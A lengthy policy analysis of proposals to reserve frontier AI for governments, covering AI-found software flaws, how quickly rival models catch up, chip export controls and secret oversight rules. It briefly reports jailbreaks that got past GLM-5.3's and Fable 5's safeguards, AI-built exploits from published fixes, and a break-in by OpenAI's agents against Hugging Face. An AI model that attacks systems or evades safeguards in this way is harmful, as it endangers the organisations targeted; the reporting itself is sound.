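The evidence so far favours the lower forecasts. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman likewise called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in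 early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

If AI has added little to productivity so far, businesses would have lost little from a past restriction, but that is weak evidence about the next five years. The models in METR's trial are now very old, and Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before GPT-5.6 and later models were released.

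### What defenders found with Mythos

For people who look for software flaws, the newest model can add far more than 10 percent in value. Mozilla worked with two Anthropic models within a few months to find flaws in its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a later version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The comparison is rough, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but effort alone is hard to credit for a twelvefold difference.

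By 22 May, about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between them, by Anthropic's count. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than it expects from human testers. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Outsiders can't check most of these results, because companies often fix their own software without saying who or what found the flaw. Epoch AI found indirect support by counting the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large software organisations published. The count for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was announced. Some of that increase may be because more people were looking.

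The public record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models find in it, which stood at 37,966 possible vulnerabilities on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported.

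The security company VulnCheck calls this record a "staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and reports that attackers are known to have used just two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) reconciles the two counts of fixes. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every repair that maintainers released, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The low number of known attacks could mean either that the flaws were unimportant or that defenders found them first.

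The main obstacle is the shortage of people to check and fix the flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe a vulnerability, according to VulnCheck. Six described minor ones, and nine had no verdict yet.

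Companies repairing their own code can move much faster, even with a weaker model. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Schneier disputes the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. The Firefox results suggest Mythos is better than at least one of them, but an organisation that already has more reports than it can handle would gain little from a better model.

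### Who was left out

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first Glasswing partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. The company added about 150 organisations in June, many from these industries. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A county hospital or a small software firm could never meet that standard. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even after the expansion, about 200 organisations were due to have access, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic expects will need it.

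Anthropic replies that early access for a few protects many others. Its best example is wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website, and the library's developers fixed it. Once devices using wolfSSL were updated, even banks that had never heard of it became safer. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* similarly argues for helping open-source maintainers first, because hospitals, banks and telephone companies all build on their code.

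This is a strong argument for shared software, if people install the repairs. It doesn't apply to software that a hospital wrote for itself. Many small organisations might not benefit from direct access either, and a small hospital may get more from a technician who installs updates than from Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and missing updates, and that poorly funded organisations with old systems struggle to use AI defences at all.

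The argument for giving a few organizations early access is much weaker if only governments get it. Cloudflare and Mozilla could search their systems quickly because they had the model, the code and the engineers who understood it, whereas a government agency would have only the model.

The June restriction briefly took the newest models away from defenders. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that security experts, in the open letter asking officials to lift it, said Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They also said it was dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders. The first claim weakens the second. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little during the suspension, although the restriction also achieved little against attackers.

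### Research that outsiders can't repeat

Scientists outside the leading AI companies already lack access to the strongest models. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. Two days earlier, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

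Mathematicians can check the main results without these models, because a computer has verified the proofs, and they can build on the theorems. But they can't run the models again to see how often the models fail or how much Pagano's guidance mattered. They also can't use the models on their own problems. That may be the greater loss, since a company has commercial reasons to pick famous problems, and most useful research is on problems that few people have heard of.

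In cryptography, outsiders may not see the result either. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the methods behind the weaknesses they disclosed in December, so independent cryptographers can't judge how serious these are or look for similar ones in other codes. The companies had a good reason for secrecy, but it still slows the people who design replacements. In laboratory science, no computer program can check a claim about a new drug or material the way it can check a proof, so other scientists would have to repeat the experiments.

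The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that open models make research easier to reproduce, since scientists can keep and share the exact system they used. Restricting access to governments would make research harder to reproduce. Today most researchers can expect to buy access to a strong model some months after its developer starts using it. Under a permanent restriction, they would have to join a government project or do without, and foreign researchers might not be allowed to join. No one has reliably estimated how much would be lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude changes in the rate of scientific discovery from their estimates of AI's value.

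### Allies without access

A restriction by one government can shut out every other government too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, both businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the most advanced model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The hospitals probably lost little at first, because the model was so new. European organisations that Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing on 2 June were in a worse position, because within two weeks the American government had restricted the newest Mythos model and at first exempted only US institutions.

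Rules based on nationality, like the one that shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers in June, could also make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The decline began before the June restriction, but a permanent restriction would give researchers another reason to work elsewhere.

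European politicians concluded that they need AI of their own. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reports. The European Commission had already proposed a package to strengthen its own chips, AI and cloud computing before Anthropic shut the models off, so the June restriction added to an existing worry.

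Almost no country can build a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The European Union hopes to build four or five sites of about that size, while a single American site, Colossus 2, already has some 550,000 chips. Europe would have to import the chips, and industrial electricity costs about twice as much there as in the United States. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it still relies on American chips and has accepted American conditions on working with China.

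National programmes can therefore spend a great deal without becoming independent. About 70 percent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, and most of those partners are American. The money allies spend duplicating American AI is also a cost of restricting it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built at great expense because the United States, though a close ally, could deny it GPS.

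A cheaper option is for a country to run open-weight models on computers it controls, where no foreign official could switch them off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a government and its critical services. The models would work well for most office tasks and much routine security work, such as sorting through records of network activity, but would be less useful against the most advanced attacks. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven.

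The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions may push other countries towards China. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. These countries had reasons to choose Chinese models before June, including price. Relying on them would be risky, since China could stop publishing its newest models at any time. But a country could keep using any older model it had saved, whereas the British hospitals lost Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off.

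## How long would a restriction keep the capability out of other hands?

A restriction keeps a capability scarce only until an equivalent becomes available elsewhere. The frontier lag is the time this takes, counted from when the capability first appears in a restricted model. Most recent measurements put it between three and eight months. A law could keep an American model restricted for ten years, but once an equivalent was available elsewhere, the law would keep the capability only from people who obeyed it.

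### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a model whose weights anyone can download and finding the date when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Edwards and Emberson (2026) averaged the gap over the first five months of 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using an index built by Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also compared countries, counting every Chinese model whether or not its weights are public.

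Hacking ability has to be measured separately. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. One was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The other was the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in April. The institute gives less weight to the network result because it has only a few such networks. Barry tested the next version, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI and reported the results in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

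| Models outside the restriction | What the test covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General ability | 6 |
| The best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| The best Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
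| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | A long simulated attack | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, has reported longer gaps in general ability. In the spring, it estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better measure of the gap.

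Nearly all these figures also count from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that restricted a model as soon as its training finished would therefore have a somewhat longer lead than the table shows.

The lag also depends on the skill. Only weeks after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, Kimi K3 beat both at designing web pages and other front-end programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. The strongest American models managed to run code of their choice through 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 through none. A government that wants to restrict hacking capabilities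 should plan around the lag in hacking, which has also been shrinking. The AI Security Institute measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

A real example of the lag began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts.

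On this account, the head start lasted a little under five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of Z.ai's model. Epoch AI's less alarming estimate is a gap of six to seven months. If that gap is measured back from GLM-5.3's release, it would put the model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos existed.

The head start over other American companies was far shorter. Epoch AI dates the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in these two models. OpenAI kept safeguards on GPT-5.5, so attackers did not get its full capability that day. But a restriction on one developer can lose much of its purpose within weeks unless it also covers that developer's rivals.

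### How a capability spreads

Other developers may develop the capability independently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so pressure on any single Chinese company would achieve little. The Chinese companies do have fewer chips, however. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI data reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

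Falling costs make up for some of that shortage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to reach a given level of ability, and everyone can reach a higher level for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead while their old capabilities spread. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

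*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites studies of general-purpose models in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that costs $550 million today would cost between about $9 million and $180 million a year later.

Using a model gets cheaper too. The AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a comparable model released five months later, on short hacking tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. If that continues, people will be able to use last year's frontier capability without a data centre or a cloud account.

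Distillation lets a developer skip some of the work by training on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of doing the same to American models for GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Neither accusation is proof, but distillation would explain why Kimi K3 is so much better at ordinary programming than at hacking. American developers block many hacking questions, so a rival would have few hacking answers to copy.

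State-only access would make distillation much harder, because a rival needs a very large number of the model's answers and only government agencies could query it. Trusted access would limit distillation less, because each additional approved company could leak answers. The delay would depend on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't measure.

Theft could reduce the lag to zero. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection could send the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop organised criminals or a dishonest employee. Companies may have improved since,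 but Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, so companies have many copies to guard. The owner has no reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

Restricting a model to the state would reduce the number of outsiders who can reach it, but insiders such as the developer's engineers, agency staff and contractors would still handle it. The NSA lost its hacking tool EternalBlue even though it had never sold it to anyone. An insider who could copy the weights would pose a much greater risk than one who could only misuse an account, because the host can close the account.

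Approved accounts are also hard to police. In June, officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners could use. No breach was established, but the suspicion shows that officials were unwilling to assume that vetting had worked.

### When the delay is long enough

Whether a restriction buys enough time depends on how fast defenders can work. Suppose the lag is L months, defenders wait S months before they can start, and they then need D months to find the flaws, write the repairs and install them. Attackers get an equivalent model after L months, so:

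months exposed = S + D − L

If the answer is zero or less, the restriction has lasted long enough. The table uses a lag of five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The other figures are illustrative.

| Defender | Wait (S) | Work (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker with early access, whose product updates itself | 0 | 2 | 3 months to spare |
| A bank with early access, repairing its own software | 0 | 4 | 1 month to spare |
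| The same bank, waiting for an agency to examine its code | 6 | 4 | 5 months exposed |
| A hospital replacing machines that nobody can update | 0 | 24 | 19 months exposed |

The bank that waits for an agency would finish just in time if others took ten months to gain the capability. If they took three, even the bank with early access would finish a month late. The hospital is exposed in every case, so it needs another form of protection, such as disconnecting the old machines from the internet.

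State-only access might lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, but it would also make most defenders wait. The bank, which waited six months for the agency, would be better off only if the lag grew by more than that.

Any regime would have difficulty with open-source software. By early November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If they did this over the seven months since Mythos Preview appeared, they fixed about 90 a month, and at that rate the rest would take more than four years.

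A fix can even help attackers if it reaches users late, because publishing it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. People can fairly safely take a few weeks to install a published fix while attackers lack such a model, but that delay becomes dangerous once attackers have one.

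For some capabilities, no plausible lag is long enough to develop a defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example that even a very good model for predicting how proteins behave may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. If a defence could take ten years or might never exist, a few months' delay only postpones the harm, so the case for restriction depends on making the lag much longer.

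### Lengthening the lag

The United States has tried to lengthen the lag mainly by limiting access to chips. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from getting round its export controls by renting American chips in other countries. Without the rule, a Chinese company that can't import the best chips could train its model in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The bureau responsible says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips (BIS 2026).

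The Commerce Department's rule on AI chip sales covers more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Data centres and chip sellers must check who ultimately owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

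It is too early to know how well this works. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In the bank example, a nine-month lag would be long enough for every defender who could finish in that time. But the rule can't affect models Chinese companies have already trained or chips they already have, so any effect will take time to appear.

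Chip controls on China would also not affect American open-weight models. On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier in general ability. To get a lag of more than six months, Congress would have to stop American companies from publishing such models as well as slow Chinese developers.

A lag of many years would need much stronger measures. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more powerful AI, describes some possible ones. States would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and inspect one another to check compliance. Monitoring need not reveal what a company is working on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,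 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* mentions one proposal in which an inspector sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. The inspector learns only whether each chip returns a solution in time. A chip that doesn't may be busy with an undeclared training run.

Barnett concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to police than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run a stolen copy.

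This is awkward for a policy of reserving AI for governments, because the policy assumes that the dangerous model exists and that the state has it. The policy would also make an international agreement harder. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military data centres and classified research, which is where a state-only model would probably be. China and the United States would each have to trust the other's military to keep to the agreed limits. The START treaties are a hopeful precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under them despite deep mistrust.

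### Why waiting makes it harder

Barnett argues that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI. Chips are spreading to more countries through smuggling and legal sales, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months. Researchers are learning to split one training run across many small sites, which would help a developer avoid monitored data centres. As training gets more efficient, officials would have to keep lowering the limit on compute and inspect smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would stop working.

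Some of these changes are much harder to undo than others. A government can change its mind about inspections, but nobody can make researchers forget a cheaper training method or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett also warns that nobody knows when changes will become irreversible, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. He recommends starting with cheap preparations, such as keeping track of chips and selling access to them over the internet instead of shipping them to many small buyers.

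His argument is strongest for chips, which governments can count now but may not be able to later. It gives less support to restricting today's models. His plan would let people keep using existing systems, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Supporters of delay can point to the thousands of flaws that Project Glasswing's participants found before anyone could use GLM-5.3. Z.ai's two-week pause suggests that even a company committed to open weights sees some value in delay.

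Critics reply that delay would make the United States lose its lead. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing to cheaper, open ones. The measurements give this objection some support. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind in general ability, so a restriction on all new American models would soon make a Chinese model the best available to the public. American developers might stay ahead in their laboratories for some time, but they would lose customers. Restricting only hacking skill would do much less commercial damage, and Chinese models are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

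The other complaint is that people can't prepare for a technology they have never used. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who could use a new model during a break-in, while a hospital with old machines gains little from immediate access and needs the months of delay more.

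Officials can also warn the public about a capability without releasing it. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 helped prompt international warnings to prepare, months before the weights of a comparable model were public. But warnings do not fix vulnerable systems, so a delay is worth its drawbacks only if the organisations at risk can use the model, or have someone with access examine their systems, before attackers get a comparable one.

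## What does secrecy do to oversight?

When only a government can use a model, someone outside the agencies that use it has to check that it works and that officials use it lawfully. Customers, rival companies and independent researchers do much of this checking for commercial models, because they can try the product. Under state-only access, the job would fall to people with a legal right to inspect what the government does. Classification would limit what they could see and, even more, what they could tell others.

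### Who could look inside

Members of Congress can read classified material without a clearance, demand documents and withhold an agency's funding. But agencies usually brief only the relevant committees on intelligence work, and few members have staff who both hold the right clearance and understand AI. A member who learns something alarming generally can't tell voters. Senator Ron Wyden knew by 2011 that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but he could only hint at it. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

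Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can see more because the law gives them access to their agency's records. They report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency. But a defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told, and a president can dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

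Legislators and inspectors general would also need direct access to the model. Otherwise they would rely on test results from an agency that wants to keep using it.

Judges can read secret evidence, but only after somebody sues, and someone whom a secret AI system wrongly marks as a threat may never know. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance could not sue because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was illegal. Those plaintiffs could sue because a document Edward Snowden leaked proved that the NSA had their records.

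Journalists depend on leaks like Snowden's and on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and many reporters now use the law only for book-length projects. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI tools. A model whose existence was classified would be even harder for reporters to investigate.

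A model's developer knows the model's faults best. If it hosts the model, it may also notice misuse and can cut the user off. The government would probably run a classified system on its own machines, and the few company engineers with clearances could not discuss what they saw with their colleagues.

### Memorandum 11

American policy already discourages developers from acting as a check. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets rules for AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. Its main purpose is speed, and it gave officials 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. The defence secretary had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and must review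 it every year.

The memorandum also bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, build in ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable. The privacy group EPIC complains of "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, was more positive. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical staff.

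The limits depend on commanders and agency heads, who are responsible for their own agencies' compliance. The memorandum gives no enforcement role to Congress or inspectors general and, like most such documents, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Existing surveillance and privacy laws still apply, so an inspector general could investigate breaches of those laws.

The penalties for companies are much clearer. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with firms that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable a system that personnel rely on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's approval. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

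The government has a good reason for that rule. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, and a supplier that could switch off a model during a military operation would be dangerous. But the rule would also prevent a developer from withdrawing its model after discovering that an agency was using it for illegal surveillance. The developer could complain to officials or sue, but it probably could not explain why in public.

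The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge the whole policy. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose companion guidance publicly listed ways agencies could not use AI.

### A framework that few people have read

The rules for reviewing companies' models before release are also secret. The benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August briefing on the framework included some smaller companies. But officials generally left smaller and open-source firms out of their discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

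Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that the first release, 132 pages of records, was almost entirely redacted. On 30 October the government withheld all of the next 60 pages. The index that officials had to provide, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.

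The index's one useful disclosure is a list of 28 records, nearly all of them emails, notifying AI companies of the trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. The list supports July reports that officials were approving developers' early users, but it doesn't show that officials approve public releases.

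In August, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still changing (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). In the lawsuit, the government went further, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the companies' commercial secrets, the confidentiality of advice to the President, and a law protecting shared information about cyber threats.

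The claim of grave damage is hard to reconcile with how officials have treated the framework. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the document later, or classified only parts of it. But it also says that it can't separate even one passage for release, which is surprising for a text that describes a voluntary programme to private companies. No court had ruled on these claims by early November.

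The critics come from across the political spectrum. Twenty-eight groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Public Citizen, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but they object that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it to write a law. In October two Democratic senators asked officials how far industry had influenced the text (Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026)). Kristian Stout, a free-market scholar who liked most of the executive order, warned that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" (International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security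 Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)).

### Which parts need secrecy

Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". That distinction is roughly right. Tillipman makes a similar one in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), arguing that developers would almost immediately tune their models to any test whose questions and scoring they could read. Open models' weaker results on private tests support her argument.

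| Part of the rules | Keep it secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, attack methods and detailed scoring | Yes | Developers could train models on them, and attackers could copy them |
| The exact score that makes a model "covered" | Perhaps | A developer could aim just below it, but can't prepare without a general description |
| The kinds of ability tested | No | The executive order already names hacking |
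| The steps, time limits and appeals | No | Companies can't follow rules they haven't read |
| The legal basis | No | Courts and Congress have to judge it, though private legal advice can stay private |
| The names of early users | For a time | Thieves might target them, but numbers and types of organisation give little away |
| The results for a particular model | For a time | They may reveal flaws that nobody has repaired |

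Hacking is one of the easier AI abilities to describe in public. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that hacking tests are relatively objective, because the model either exploits a real flaw or doesn't. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes results for named models, with a general description of each exercise.

### What outsiders catch

Secrecy can also leave a model less safe, because the people who build and test a system tend to miss the same things. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials recover the keys. Its cipher was classified, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to study it in secret, and they found no significant weakness. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a device that used the same system and found a way to keep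 the encryption while preventing officials from recovering the keys. The secret review had examined the cipher, but the flaw was in another part of the design.

Outsiders have found similar gaps in AI companies' work. Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5 within days of its release. Hugging Face analyzed a break-in by OpenAI's agents and counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days, Mitchell reports. An agency's secret model could still have careful testers, but far fewer, and a victim like Hugging Face might never learn whose model had attacked it.

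The government's evaluators have become less independent of the White House. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to Tillipman. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). It later published its joint test of Kimi K3, so the pause either ended or did not cover every model. By November officials had asked staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

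Meanwhile, AI companies were letting more outsiders in. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

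OpenAI chose more organisations with narrower tasks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

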